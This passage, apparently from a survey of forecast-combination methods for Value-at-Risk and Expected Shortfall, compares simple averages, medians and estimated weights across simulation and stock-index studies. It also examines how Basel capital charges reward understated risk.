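| GJR-GARCH | 25.1 / 8.9 | 14.4 / 8.7 | 17.6 / 13.1 |
| CARE | 24.2 / 8.6 | 14.8 / 8.0 | 18.6 / 13.8 |
| CAViaR | 23.3 / 8.3 | 14.8 / 8.9 | 19.4 / 14.8 |
| Simple average of all four methods | 21.9 / 7.7 | 16.8 / 9.4 | 19.4 / 13.6 |
| Simple average without historical simulation | 25.1 / 8.8 | 16.2 / 9.5 | 19.7 / 14.6 |
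| Relative score, without historical simulation | 25.2 / 8.9 | 14.6 / 8.7 | 18.5 / 13.9 |
| Minimum score, without historical simulation | 25.2 / 8.9 | 14.6 / 8.6 | 17.8 / 13.5 |

In the GJR-GARCH market, the simple average of the three better methods matched the true model on VaR, with a skill score of 25.1. Adding historical simulation cut the average's score to 21.9, which is worse than any of the three methods scored alone. Relative score combining had the same skill scores with or without historical simulation, so it must have given that method almost no weight.

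The simple average did best in the alternating market, where every model in the pool is wrong. It scored 16.8 on VaR with historical simulation and 16.2 without, while no single method scored above 14.8. The weighted combinations were no better than the single methods, probably because their weights were fitted to noise in only about 20 exceedances. At the 5% level, where exceedances are five times as common, the simple average without historical simulation scored only slightly higher than the best single method, 10.8 against 10.6.

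In the CAViaR market, the simple average without historical simulation roughly tied with the CAViaR method, doing slightly better on VaR (19.7 against 19.4) and slightly worse on VaR and ES together (14.6 against 14.8). Minimum score combining, which has the most weights to estimate, did worse than both.

One series per market is weak evidence for differences of this size, because a second series would have different exceedances and could easily reverse a lead of a point or less. Researchers normally repeat a simulation many times for this reason. Taylor also scored the forecasts against the simulated losses. Comparing them with the true VaR and ES, which are known in a simulation, would have removed much of the noise. The damage from historical simulation is the most dependable result, because including it made the simple average perform worse in all three markets at the 5% level.

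### One weight between two correlation estimators

In *When Does Learning Improve Correlation Mixtures for Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall?*, He and Rachev varied only one weight, so any difference in accuracy comes from how they chose it. They forecast the 2.5% VaR and ES of four portfolios of exchange-traded funds on 3,772 days from January 2011 to December 2025. One portfolio holds 60% US shares and 40% US government bonds. The others hold five, six and eight funds respectively, including foreign shares, corporate bonds and real estate.

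Every version of the forecast uses the same GARCH volatility for each fund and the same Student-t tail. The versions differ only in the correlations between the funds. A slow estimator gives equal weight to each of the past 756 days, while a fast one reduces the weight of older days by 6% a day. For two funds with portfolio weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the correlation $\rho$ enters the portfolio variance as

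$$\sigma_p^2 = w_1^2\sigma_1^2 + w_2^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\sigma_1\sigma_2\,\rho.$$

Suppose 60% of a portfolio is in a fund with a daily volatility of 1.2% and 40% is in one with 0.7%. If the slow estimator gives a correlation of −0.3 and the fast one gives 0.3, the portfolio's volatility is 0.69% under the slow estimator and 0.85% under the fast one. Equal mixing averages the two variances, which gives a volatility of 0.773%. Averaging the two VaR and ES forecasts instead would correspond to a volatility of 0.769%, so equal mixing is very close to a simple average of the forecasts.

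To learn the weight, He and Rachev trained boosted trees, a model made of many small decision trees, to predict the next day's gap between the two estimators' FZ0 scores. The model's 12 inputs include recent volatility, how much the correlation estimates differ and the estimators' recent scores. A formula turns the predicted gap into a weight, which is one half when the gap is zero and moves towards the estimator with the better predicted score. They retrained the model every month on all the data up to that point.

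The table shows differences in average FZ0 in thousandths of a point. The first two columns of figures follow from the differences He and Rachev report. A negative number means the method named first was more accurate.

| Portfolio | Equal mixing minus slow estimator | Equal mixing minus fast estimator | Learned weight minus equal mixing | 95% interval for the learned weight's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
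| Shares and bonds | −31.2 | +5.8 | −1.7 | −3.5 to +0.2 |
| Five funds | −13.2 | −4.5 | −0.03 | −1.2 to +1.5 |
| Six funds | −5.6 | −6.3 | −0.1 | −0.9 to +0.9 |
| Eight funds | +2.2 | −11.9 | +0.3 | −0.3 to +1.0 |

On the stock-bond portfolio, the learned weight beat the slow estimator by 0.0329, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But equal mixing achieved 0.0312 of that gain without any learning, so the learned weight added only 0.0017. For comparison, overstating volatility by 13% when forecasting normally distributed losses would worsen this score by about 0.032, and overstating it by 3% would worsen it by about 0.002.

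He and Rachev repeated the comparison with shorter and longer estimation windows, which makes 12 comparisons between the learned weight and equal mixing. Equal mixing had the better average score in eight. One difference was significant in favour of the learned weight and another in favour of equal mixing, but neither remained significant after Holm's correction for the number of tests. They also split the days by market conditions, such as high or low volatility, in 60 overlapping ways. Three of the 60 intervals excluded zero, the number expected by chance. Two of these favoured the learned weight and one equal mixing.

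An equal mix of the fast and slow estimators beat both of them on the portfolios of five and six funds, but lost to the fast one on the stock-bond portfolio and to the slow one on the portfolio of eight funds. Each estimator beat the other on two of the four portfolios.

Choosing a weight in advance was also unreliable when done separately for each portfolio. He and Rachev chose each portfolio's weight by its score in 2010, a year that should contain only about six exceedances, and kept it for the next 15 years. The chosen weight beat equal mixing on the stock-bond and eight-fund portfolios and lost to it on the other two. They also tested a form of dynamic selection that each day used whichever estimator had scored better over the previous 63 days. On the stock-bond portfolio its average score was −4.192, compared with −4.197 for equal mixing and −4.203 for the fast estimator.

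The learned weight had little chance of beating equal mixing because the two were nearly the same. The weight averaged between 0.49 and 0.51 on every portfolio, with a standard deviation of at most 0.031. On all four portfolios, the trees predicted the score gap less accurately than its past average did, and the predicted gaps were so small that the formula left the weight near one half. This is evidence that these 12 inputs contain little usable information about which estimator will do better, but it does not show that a good signal would be worthless.

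He and Rachev also tested bolder rules by amplifying the predictions, training a simpler model directly on the mixture's FZ0 score, and using separate weights in each of four market states. The four-state weights fitted directly to the score varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.27 to 0.37, but none of these rules significantly improved the forecasts.

An equal mix of two crude estimators also did about as well as dynamic conditional correlation (DCC), a standard model that lets correlations change daily and estimates how quickly they change. DCC beat the slow estimator by 0.0304 on the stock-bond portfolio, but it differed from the equal mix by at most 0.0011 on any portfolio, and every interval for that difference included zero.

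This evidence has limits. He and Rachev had already examined the same historical period while developing their method, and they used only funds that still exist. The 2008–09 crisis is in the training data but not in the evaluation period. The intervals rule out a large gain on these portfolios, but the test combined two correlation estimators, which differ in far fewer ways than GARCH, CAViaR and range-based forecasts do.

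### When a strong signal helps

He and Rachev also ran simulations, in which they could control how much there was to learn. One set covered eight kinds of market, with 50 independent series of each. Correlation was either stable or switched every 250 days, shocks were normal or Student-t, and portfolios held two or eight assets. After correction, the learned weight didn't significantly beat equal mixing on FZ0 in any of the eight markets.

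The true ES is known in a simulation, so each forecast's error can also be measured against it. The learned weight had a smaller error than equal mixing in six of the eight markets, but the reduction in the typical percentage error was less than 0.07 percentage points, too small for a risk manager to notice. Forecasts with the learned weight were also closer to the true ES than those from the 63-day switching rule in all eight markets, so mixing the estimators was safer than switching between them.

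In another simulation, the correlation between two assets was either −0.6 or 0.8 each day, and the forecaster saw a signal before the day began. In one version the signal was useless, and in the other it pointed to the right correlation about 95% of the time. He and Rachev compared two learners on 128 series of 1,000 days. One was a boosted-tree model whose trees each make a single split, and the other was a ridge regression whose inputs included products of the signal and the difference between the two estimators' variances.

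The table gives each learner's gain over equal mixing in thousandths of an FZ0 point.

| Shocks | Signal | Boosted trees | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Useless | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Normal | Strong | 0.21 | 2.37 |
| Student-t | Useless | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Student-t | Strong | 0.07 | 1.20 |

A strong signal roughly quadrupled the ridge regression's gain but did not help the boosted trees. With Student-t shocks, the trees did significantly worse relative to equal mixing when the signal was strong than when it was useless.

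The likely reason is that the signal matters only through its interaction with another input. A high correlation means a volatile portfolio, which favours whichever estimator currently gives the higher variance. That can be either one, so the signal alone is almost no help in choosing between them. A tree with a single split uses only one input, and a sum of such trees can't represent an interaction between inputs. The ridge regression could use the signal because He and Rachev had included the right interaction among its inputs. Forecasters working with real data rarely know which interaction to include.

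Even when He and Rachev put the exact expected score gap into their formula, with a strong signal and normal shocks, the resulting weight scored 0.0216 worse than the best possible weight. That difference is nine times the ridge regression's whole gain. On 99.9% of days the best choice was to put all the weight on one estimator, but the formula spread the weight more evenly. Mixing hedges against not knowing which forecast is better, so it loses accuracy when the forecaster does know.

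Even the best possible weight scored 0.077 worse than the true VaR and ES, almost entirely because the true volatility lay outside the range of the two estimates. Both estimators use past days, when the correlation was high about half the time, so neither could come close to the true volatility on a day when the correlation was known to be −0.6 or 0.8. The signal would have helped more in forecasting volatility than in choosing the weight.

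### Studies that report gains from estimated weights

Several studies report gains from estimated weights, but they often compare the weighted combination with single models instead of a simple average. Wu, Zhang and Zeng (2026), in *Expected Shortfall Model Averaging*, combined regression models that each forecast the tail of a return from a different set of economic variables, such as interest rates and dividend yields.

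They estimate the weights in two stages. They begin by averaging quantile regressions to get a VaR forecast $q$, with weights chosen by cross-validation, which means scoring each model on parts of the data that its estimation left out. Next they calculate for each past date, writing losses as positive numbers,

$$Z = q + \frac{\max(L-q,\,0)}{\alpha}.$$

If $q$ is the true VaR, the expected value of $Z$ is the true ES, so an ordinary least-squares regression of $Z$ on the economic variables forecasts ES. A further round of cross-validation, this time with squared errors, sets the weights on the ES models. This approach avoids minimising the joint score.

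Moderate errors in the VaR stage have little effect on the result. The expected value of $Z$ is the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise to find ES, and any smooth function is nearly flat around its minimum. For a standard normal loss at the 2.5% level, a VaR that is 10% too high raises the expected value of $Z$ from 2.34 to 2.38, an error of 1.7%.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on monthly S&P 500 returns in excess of the risk-free rate from 1950 to 2020. They averaged 15 models, each adding one variable to the previous model. They compared the method with others, including the joint method of Jiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Optimal Model Averaging for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall Regression*. The joint method chooses one set of weights for VaR and another for ES in a single step, using a jackknife criterion that leaves out observations and scores the forecasts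 of them.

The figures below are for the 5% level. Each is the average amount by which a method's FZ0 score exceeded that month's lowest score among all methods. Lower is better, and the difference between two methods' figures equals the difference between their average FZ0 scores.

| Estimation window | Two-stage averaging | Joint averaging | One model with all variables | One model with selected variables |
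|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 100 months | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.810 | 0.418 |
| Last 400 months | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.255 |
| All past months, starting with 100 | 0.164 | 0.206 | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| All past months, starting with 400 | 0.154 | 0.218 | 0.191 | 0.219 |

Two-stage averaging beat both single models in every row, by between 0.037 and 0.54. These gains are much larger than the 0.0017 that He and Rachev found, but Wu and colleagues didn't test against equal weights. A single regression with 14 economic variables and 100 months of data, of which about five should be exceedances, is likely to overfit badly, and a simple average of the 15 models might also have avoided much of that error. The results support averaging rather than relying on one regression, but they don't show that the estimated weights were better than equal ones.

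The comparison between the two averaging methods also depended on how Wu and colleagues ranked the variables before building the models. When they used a different measure, the lead of two-stage averaging over joint averaging at the 5% level fell from 0.042 to 0.004 with all past months, starting with 100. With rolling windows of 100 and 200 months, joint averaging was ahead.

Their other application forecast US economic growth from 206 quarters of data, using past growth and indices of financial conditions and economic activity. They averaged 64 models. With all past quarters, two-stage averaging had the lowest error in every case. With short rolling windows at the 5% level, its error was clearly higher than that of a single regression with selected variables, at 0.149 against 0.095 for 48 quarters and 0.210 against 0.078 for 72. A window of 48 quarters should contain only two or three exceedances,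 which is very little data for estimating 64 weights. The joint method was much worse here, with errors of up to 3.1.

In Wu and colleagues' simulations with 100 observations at the 5% level and variables that explained half the variation in returns, the excess error of two-stage averaging was 0.55, against 1.12 for the full model and 1.82 for joint averaging. With 400 observations and variables that explained 90%, a single robust regression, designed to limit the influence of extreme observations, did better than two-stage averaging (1.04 against 1.29). Averaging helps less when there is plenty of data and the variables are very informative, because model uncertainty then matters less. With 400 observations, two-stage averaging took under a second and joint averaging took nearly nine minutes.

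Jiao and colleagues report good results for joint averaging in simulations and three applications. They also prove that their weights become as accurate as the best possible weights as the sample grows, so in the limit no equal-weighted average of the same models can beat them. The proof doesn't settle the practical question, because the forecast combination puzzle arises in samples of limited size. Xinyu Zhang, an author of this paper, also co-wrote the later one, which found joint averaging unstable in some small samples.

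Weights can also vary with economic conditions. *Forecast combination for tail risk with regulator-aware decision trees* (Tetereva and Kazak, 2026), which He and Rachev describe as the closest work to their own, uses decision trees to combine VaR and ES forecasts directly, with weights that change between macroeconomic and financial regimes. Any such method must estimate each regime's weights from that regime's exceedances. If a tree divides 1,800 days equally into four regimes, each should have about 11 exceedances at the 2.5% level. Penalising extreme weights is one way to cope with so little data. *Learning about tail risk* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies penalised combinations of VaR and ES forecasts, alongside machine-learning estimates of the tail.

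Bayer's *Combining Value-at-Risk Forecasts Using Penalized Quantile Regression* (2017, published in a journal in 2018) contains the clearest claim that estimated weights beat simple ones. Bayer combined the 1% VaR forecasts of 17 common models for the 30 shares in the Dow Jones Industrial Average over eight years that include the 2007–08 crisis. He didn't consider ES.

Bayer's main concern was that the forecasts are highly correlated, with some pairs above 99%. Quantile regression then tends to give one forecast in a pair a large positive weight and the other a large negative one. For example, with weights of 5 and −4, forecasts of 2.0 and 2.1 combine to 1.6. If the two forecasts swap values the next day, the combination jumps to 2.5, although each forecast has moved by only 0.1.

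To prevent this, he adds an elastic net penalty to the average quantile score:

$$\lambda\left(\delta\sum_{i=1}^{M}|b_i| + \frac{1-\delta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}b_i^2\right).$$

With $\delta=1$ the penalty is a lasso, which can drop models by setting their weights to exactly zero. With $\delta=0$ it is a ridge penalty, which keeps every model. Bayer also tried $\delta=0.5$. The weights need not sum to one, and the penalty doesn't apply to the constant. A very large $\lambda$ therefore pulls the forecast towards a constant VaR equal to the past quantile of returns, not towards the simple average as in Taylor and Wang's version.

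The penalised combinations had the fewest rejections in calibration tests and, in Bayer's words, "comparably low" quantile scores. He concluded that his data don't show the forecast combination puzzle and that "complexity pays off", which implies that simple combinations were among the rivals. But his strongest evidence is the count of rejections, which doesn't measure accuracy. The regression's constant also helps to correct the number of exceedances, which one of his two calibration tests checks, and a simple average has no such correction.

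The gain was largest during the crisis. The lasso and the elastic net did better than the ridge penalty in the volatile part of the sample, but worse in the calm part. Dropping models probably helped most when some were failing badly, while in calm markets the models were closer to one another and there was less reason to exclude any.

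## The median forecast and the 2008–09 crisis: coverage and bank capital

Bayer found that combining forecasts helped most in volatile markets, and several other studies test combinations on the 2008–09 crisis. Banks' own models were already failing in 2007. A 1% VaR should be exceeded about 0.6 times a quarter, but in the third quarter of 2007 JPMorgan Chase reported 5 exceedances, Credit Suisse 7 and UBS 16. *How Risky is the Value at Risk?* (Chiriac and Pohlmeier, 2010) takes the banks' figures from the risk specialist Philippe Jorion.

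Most of these studies evaluate forecasts by their exceedances and the capital a bank would have had to hold, and few use a consistent scoring function.

### The Basel II capital charge

Basel II, the 2004 international agreement on bank capital, let banks use their own models to forecast a 1% VaR. The capital a bank had to hold against trading losses was

$$\mathrm{Charge}_t=\max\left\{\mathrm{VaR}_{t-1},\ (3+k)\,\overline{\mathrm{VaR}}_{60}\right\},$$

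where $\overline{\mathrm{VaR}}_{60}$ is the average VaR forecast over the previous 60 trading days. The penalty $k$ depends on the number of exceedances in the past 250 days.

| Exceedances | 0–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Regulators call these the green zone (up to four exceedances), the yellow zone (five to nine) and the red zone (ten or more). A bank in the red zone could also lose permission to use its own model. The multiplier of three allows for errors in the model, such as simplifying assumptions and small samples.

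A bank whose VaR averages 2% of its portfolio must hold 6% in capital if it has had three exceedances and 7% if it has had six. Yesterday's VaR affects the charge only when it is more than three times the recent average, which is rare.

### The median on the S&P 500

McAleer, Jiménez-Martín and Pérez-Amaral (2010; journal version 2013) make the main case for the median in *GFC-Robust Risk Management Strategies under the Basel Accord* (GFC stands for global financial crisis). They forecast the 1% VaR of the S&P 500 with ten models: EWMA and three versions each of GARCH, GJR-GARCH and EGARCH, with normal, Student-t and generalised normal shocks. EGARCH models the logarithm of the variance and allows a rise in prices to lower volatility while a fall raises it. The generalised normal can have fatter tails than the normal.

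They then tried twelve combinations of the ten forecasts: the lowest, the highest, the simple average, and every tenth percentile from the 10th to the 90th, which includes the median. They divided January 2008 to March 2010 into three periods, splitting at the index's peak on 11 August 2008 and its low on 9 March 2009. The periods before, during and after the crisis have roughly 160, 150 and 265 trading days, so a correct 1% VaR should have one or two exceedances in each of the first two and two or three in the last.

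The table gives the average capital charge as a percentage of the portfolio's value, with the number of exceedances in brackets. The last column is the sum of the quantile scores that McAleer and colleagues report for the three periods, and a lower total is better.

| Forecast | Before | During | After | Total quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest of the ten | 11.78 (1) | 25.26 (2) | 13.99 (1) | 33.76 |
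| Simple average | 9.77 (1) | 20.73 (3) | 11.11 (3) | 31.24 |
| Median | 9.71 (1) | 20.57 (3) | 10.95 (4) | 31.37 |
| Lowest of the ten | 8.45 (6) | 20.01 (11) | 9.71 (10) | 38.69 |
| EWMA | 9.03 (4) | 22.51 (6) | 11.19 (5) | 33.43 |
| EGARCH, normal shocks | 8.87 (4) | 19.92 (10) | 9.92 (10) | 37.83 |
| EGARCH, Student-t shocks | 10.75 (1) | 20.95 (2) | 11.14 (4) | 31.41 |

McAleer and colleagues call a strategy crisis-robust if a bank can keep it unchanged before, during and after a crisis and have fairly low capital charges and few exceedances. The strategy doesn't have to be the best in any period. The median meets this definition. EWMA had lower capital charges than the median before the crisis, but during the crisis its charges were almost two percentage points higher than the median's and it had twice as many exceedances. EGARCH with Student-t shocks had slightly higher charges than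 the median in all three periods.

The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one index and one crisis, and the median had only eight exceedances in total. McAleer and colleagues also chose the median after comparing all twelve combinations on the same data, and they set the period boundaries with hindsight. Their "before" period was not calm, since Chiriac and Pohlmeier date the start of the crisis to July 2007.

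McAleer and colleagues applied the formula to one-day forecasts, while the rules require a ten-day horizon, and countries had not fully implemented Basel II at the time. The charges therefore differ from those a real bank would have faced, but this matters little for comparing forecasts.

### Why the charge is a poor yardstick

A larger problem is that the formula can require less capital from a bank that understates its risk. Suppose daily losses are normal with constant volatility, so the true 1% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations. If a bank reports a VaR 10% too low, losses exceed it on about 1.8% of days. In slightly more than half of all years this produces four exceedances or fewer, so the bank incurs no penalty and holds capital of 2.7 times the true VaR instead of 3 times.

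In other years the bank pays a penalty, but on average the penalties are smaller than the saving. The next table shows the average charge after penalties, as a multiple of the true VaR.

| Reported VaR as a share of the true VaR | Days with an exceedance | Average charge | Chance of ten or more exceedances in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 3.05 | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 2.94 | 2% |
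| 80% | 3.1% | 2.93 | 26% |
| 70% | 5.2% | 2.77 | 84% |

Honest reporting produces the highest capital charge in the table, and overstating the VaR by 10% would raise the charge further, to about 3.3 times the true VaR. The penalty also stops growing at ten exceedances, so a bank that reported half the true VaR would face a charge of only about twice the true VaR. The only real deterrent at that point is the threat of losing approval for the model.

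Understating VaR saves a bank more capital when losses have fat tails. If losses follow a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom, they exceed a VaR that is 10% too low on only 1.4% of days. The saving is about 7%, compared with 4% under normal losses.

The S&P 500 results show the same problem. The lowest of the ten forecasts had a smaller charge than the median in all three periods, although it had 27 exceedances in total when fewer than six should have occurred. During the crisis, the penalty raised the charge for forecasts slightly milder than the median. The 40th percentile had five exceedances and a charge of 22.29%, compared with three and 20.57% for the median. But the charge fell again for even milder forecasts, to 20.97% for the 10th percentile, which had ten exceedances.

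Capital charges alone would therefore have favoured the lowest forecast over the median. The median looks best only if exceedances count as a separate criterion, and the formula does not determine how much weight they should get.

The quantile score avoids this problem because it is consistent for VaR. On this score, the lowest forecast ranks last among all 22 single and combined forecasts. The simple average ranks first, the median second and EGARCH with Student-t shocks third. The simple average improves on the ten single models' average total of 33.14 by about 6%. This supports combining forecasts, but not the median in particular, because the median and the simple average differ by only 0.4%, which is far too small to be meaningful in a sample with so few exceedances.

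### Nine indices and extreme-value models

McAleer, Jiménez-Martín and Pérez-Amaral (2013) repeated the comparison in *International Evidence on GFC-Robust Forecasts for Risk Management under the Basel Accord*, using nine stock indices from Europe, the United States, Japan and Hong Kong, with data up to October 2010. They scaled exceedances to a 250-day year and considered more than eight too close to the red zone.

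During the crisis, the lowest forecast went over that limit on seven of the nine indices and EWMA on five. The median did so only on the FTSE 100, where it had about 11 exceedances a year, and after the crisis it stayed under the limit on all nine. Its capital savings were less consistent. EWMA required less capital than the median on eight indices before the crisis, and the median required less on only five during the crisis and five after it. The median's main advantage over EWMA is therefore that it had fewer exceedances when markets were turbulent.

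The median also did well on the quantile score during the crisis, when it beat EWMA, EGARCH with normal shocks and the lowest forecast in 26 of 27 comparisons. It did not do better than the simple average, which, across the nine indices and three periods, ranked higher than the median in 15 of 27 cases.

The nine indices also provide less evidence than nine independent series would, because their returns move together. The S&P 500 and the Dow Jones had a correlation of 0.97, and correlations among the five European indices ranged from 0.77 to 0.89. All nine went through the same crisis.

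The first two studies used only models that forecast volatility, so Jimenez-Martin, McAleer and colleagues (2013), in *GFC-robust risk management under the Basel Accord using extreme value methodologies*, added models of the tail itself. These include the extreme-value variant of filtered historical simulation and DPOT (duration-based peaks over threshold), which uses the time since recent large losses. If the last three large losses came close together, DPOT forecasts that the next one will be bigger.

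An earlier presentation of this work, Araújo Santos, Jiménez-Martin and colleagues (2011), in *Value-at-Risk model based on Extreme Value Theory*, gives results for the S&P 500 up to March 2011. They first dropped every method that entered the red zone in any period. This removed EWMA, GARCH and GJR-GARCH with normal shocks, one version of DPOT and the lowest forecast. Among the rest, a different model had the smallest charge in each period:

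| Period | Cheapest method | Average charge (%) | Median's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | GARCH, generalised normal shocks | 9.32 | 3rd |
| During | DPOT, second version | 19.73 | 3rd |
| After | GJR-GARCH, generalised normal shocks | 10.47 | 2nd |

This is good evidence for the median, because nobody could have known in advance which model would have the lowest capital charge in each period. But the crisis results again show the weakness of ranking methods by that charge. Losses exceeded the winning method's 1% VaR on 4.8% of days, yet it had the lowest charge of the methods that remained. Araújo Santos and colleagues acknowledge that a bank may strategically under-report or over-report its VaR to reduce its capital.

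Jimenez-Martin and colleagues argue that the median should be especially useful in a crisis because, unlike the mean, it isn't affected by extreme forecasts. But this is a drawback when the few extreme forecasts are right, as in the earlier example of a jump in volatility.

### Weights chosen by coverage

Chiriac and Pohlmeier used the crisis to test combinations with estimated weights, but first checked how well single models did. They built three portfolios of 30 US shares each, from small, medium-sized and large companies, and forecast the 1% VaR from January 2007 to July 2009. They estimated each model on all the data since a fixed starting date, so data from 1987 included that year's stock market crash, while data from 2005 included no crash.

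The table shows how often losses exceeded the 1% VaR between 18 July 2007 and 2 July 2009, a period of 510 days. All the forecasts use a GARCH model for volatility.

| Shocks | Data from | Small companies (%) | Medium-sized companies (%) | Large companies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1987 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 2005 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Student-t | 1987 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Student-t | 2005 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
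| Extreme-value tail | 1987 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Extreme-value tail | 2005 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The model with normal shocks failed on every portfolio, however much data it used. The extreme-value model with data from 1987 onward stayed in the green zone on all three, both in the crisis and in the calm first half of 2007, when it had one exceedance on each. So a single well-chosen model could have coped with the crisis without being combined with others. But that choice is much easier to make with hindsight, and Chiriac and Pohlmeier note that before the crisis banks commonly used only the most recent two years of data.

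Because the models' performance varied so much, they proposed two ways to estimate combining weights. One chooses the weights that do best on past data under Christoffersen's coverage test, which covers both whether the number of exceedances is about right and whether they cluster. The other uses quantile regression. Halbleib and Pohlmeier (2012) developed this work further in *Improving the value at risk forecasts* and report that the new combinations outperformed the standard methods overall, including in the crisis.

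Inaccurate forecasts can pass a coverage test, so choosing weights by coverage has a weakness that quantile regression does not. Weights chosen this way are also likely to do well on coverage tests, which Chiriac and Pohlmeier use to judge their forecasts. That makes it hard to tell how much more accurate the combinations are.

### Weights chosen by realised volatility

Andreou, Kourouyiannis and Kourtellos (2010), in *Value at Risk and Expected Shortfall*, a paper for the European Financial Management Association, also combined ES forecasts. They used 24 models, covering every combination of four GARCH-type volatility equations, two shock distributions and three ways of modelling the tail. The tests covered the S&P 500 from 1996 to August 2009 and five other indices from June 2006 to August 2009.

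Their combinations work differently from those of Taylor or McAleer and colleagues. To get a proxy for each day's true VaR, they divide past returns by realised volatility, take a quantile of the results, and multiply it by that day's realised volatility, calculated from five-minute prices. They then run many regressions of this proxy on its value the day before and on the models' forecasts, using a different set of forecasts each time. They average the results with six weighting rules, one of which weights each regression by the inverse of its past error variance, as Bates and Granger proposed.

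On the S&P 500, only five of the 24 single models passed Christoffersen's coverage test at all five probability levels from 10% to 0.5%. The six combinations, each tried with three measures of realised volatility, gave 18 versions, which together failed only two of 90 tests.

That result depends on how strict the test is. Andreou and colleagues rejected a forecast only at the 1% significance level. At the more usual 5% level, 13 of the 18 combinations would have failed for the 1% VaR, while all four GARCH-type models with a simple Student-t distribution would have passed. The combinations tended to overstate risk this far into the tail, which is a safer error for a bank than understating it, as most single models did.

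The combinations did better on the other five indices. For the 1% VaR, only seven of the 24 models passed the dynamic quantile test on the FTSE 100, and no more than four passed on all five indices. The combinations failed four of 90 tests, and none of these failures occurred with the realised volatility measure least sensitive to price jumps.

For the 1% ES of the S&P 500, the best combination had a mean squared error 17% lower than the best single model, a GJR-type model with Student-t shocks. All six combinations beat all 24 single models. Andreou and colleagues measured these errors against a proxy for the true ES based on realised volatility, and they fitted the combination weights to nearly the same target. The combinations also used intraday prices, while the single models used only daily returns, so some of the gain probably comes from better data rather than from combining. Andreou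 and colleagues did not test a simple average or a median, so their results can't show whether the estimated weights were needed.

### Simple averages against quantile regression

In *Application of Forecast Combination in Volatility Modelling*, a 2011 conference paper, James and Chan compared a simple average of VaR forecasts with a combination whose weights were estimated by quantile regression. They forecast the VaR of the S&P 500 and the FTSE index from January 1996 to August 2010 with four models. The models were EGARCH; integrated GARCH, in which the effect of a shock on volatility forecasts never fades; a stochastic volatility model, in which volatility has random shocks of its own; and a model that uses the volatility implied by option prices.

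The table gives the p-values of Christoffersen's test, which rejects a forecast at the usual 5% level when the value is below 0.05.

| Forecast | S&P 500, 1% | S&P 500, 2% | S&P 500, 5% | FTSE, 1% | FTSE, 2% | FTSE, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.951 | 0.743 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.815 | 0.631 |
| Quantile regression | <0.001 | 0.009 | 0.731 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.734 |
| Integrated GARCH | 0.407 | 0.252 | 0.481 | 0.632 | 0.815 | 0.366 |

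The simple average passed every test. James and Chan also ranked the six forecasts by how close their exceedance rates were to the target, and the simple average came first or second every time. Quantile regression came last at the 1% level on both indices but first at the 5% level. James and Chan attribute this to the small number of exceedances at the 1% level, which agrees with the theory on estimated weights.

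The simple average did well even though half the models in its pool did badly. The stochastic volatility and implied volatility models failed the test at every level on both indices. Their errors may have been in opposite directions and partly cancelled, but the p-values don't show the direction of the errors.

Integrated GARCH also passed every test, so the study does not show that a bank using that model would have gained from averaging. The rankings depend only on the number of exceedances, so they don't show which forecast followed changes in risk most closely.

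### The rules that replaced the formula

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules, has since replaced the 1% VaR in the formula with the 2.5% ES, which regulators call 97.5% ES. The change applies to banks that use their own models and is part of the revised market-risk standard completed in 2019. For normal losses the two measures are almost the same, with the ES at 2.34 standard deviations and the VaR at 2.33. For Student-t losses with four degrees of freedom, the ES is about 7% higher than the VaR, so the new measure responds more to fat tails.

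The change makes bank capital depend directly on the accuracy of ES forecasts, and most of the crisis studies didn't consider ES. Banks still have an incentive to understate risk. The new multiplier starts at 1.5 and rises to 2 as exceedances of the VaR accumulate, so the largest penalty is a third of the basic charge, as it was under Basel II.

Banks have been slow to move to expected shortfall. The European Banking Authority was still comparing banks' internal models by their VaR and stressed VaR in the results it published in June 2026. Stressed VaR, which regulators added after the crisis, is the VaR today's portfolio would have if markets behaved as they did in a past period of severe losses.

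## Comparisons on stock indices under joint scores

Unlike the crisis studies, three later studies of stock indices score VaR and ES forecasts jointly, so they measure how accurate a combination is as well as whether it passes a test. Taylor combined up to five methods, Amendola and colleagues 32, and Taylor and Wang up to 90. In each study, some combination did at least as well as the typical single model, but the simple average was competitive in some pools and weak in others.

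### Three study designs

| | Taylor | Taylor and Wang | Amendola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indices | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Methods in the pool | 5, or 4 without historical simulation | 90, 27, 14 or 6 | 32 |
| Probability levels | 1% and 5% | 2.5% | 1% and 2.5% |
| Days used to fit each model | 2,000 | 1,800 or 900 | 1,000 |
| Test days per index | 2,000, to May 2017 | 1,800, to May 2022 | 876 for the S&P 500, to June 2022 |
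| Expected exceedances per index | 20 and 100 | 45 | 9 and 22 for the S&P 500 |
| Single-model benchmark | Each method over the whole test period | Dynamic selection | Each method over the whole test period |

Taylor's test period begins in about mid-2009, after the worst of the financial crisis. The other two test periods include the crash of March 2020, which makes up a larger part of Amendola and colleagues' period because it is shorter. Their nine indices also include those of China, India, Mexico and Brazil.

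The studies differ more in their benchmarks. Taylor and Wang don't report scores for the 90 individual methods, so their results can't show whether a combination beat the one that turned out best. The other two studies can't show whether a combination beat dynamic selection.

### Four good methods and one bad one

The table gives Taylor's AL skill scores, averaged over the five indices, with historical simulation as the benchmark. It also splits the 1% results into the first and last 1,000 test days.

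| Method | 1%, all days | 1%, first half | 1%, second half | 5%, all days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GJR-GARCH | 8.7 | 12.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
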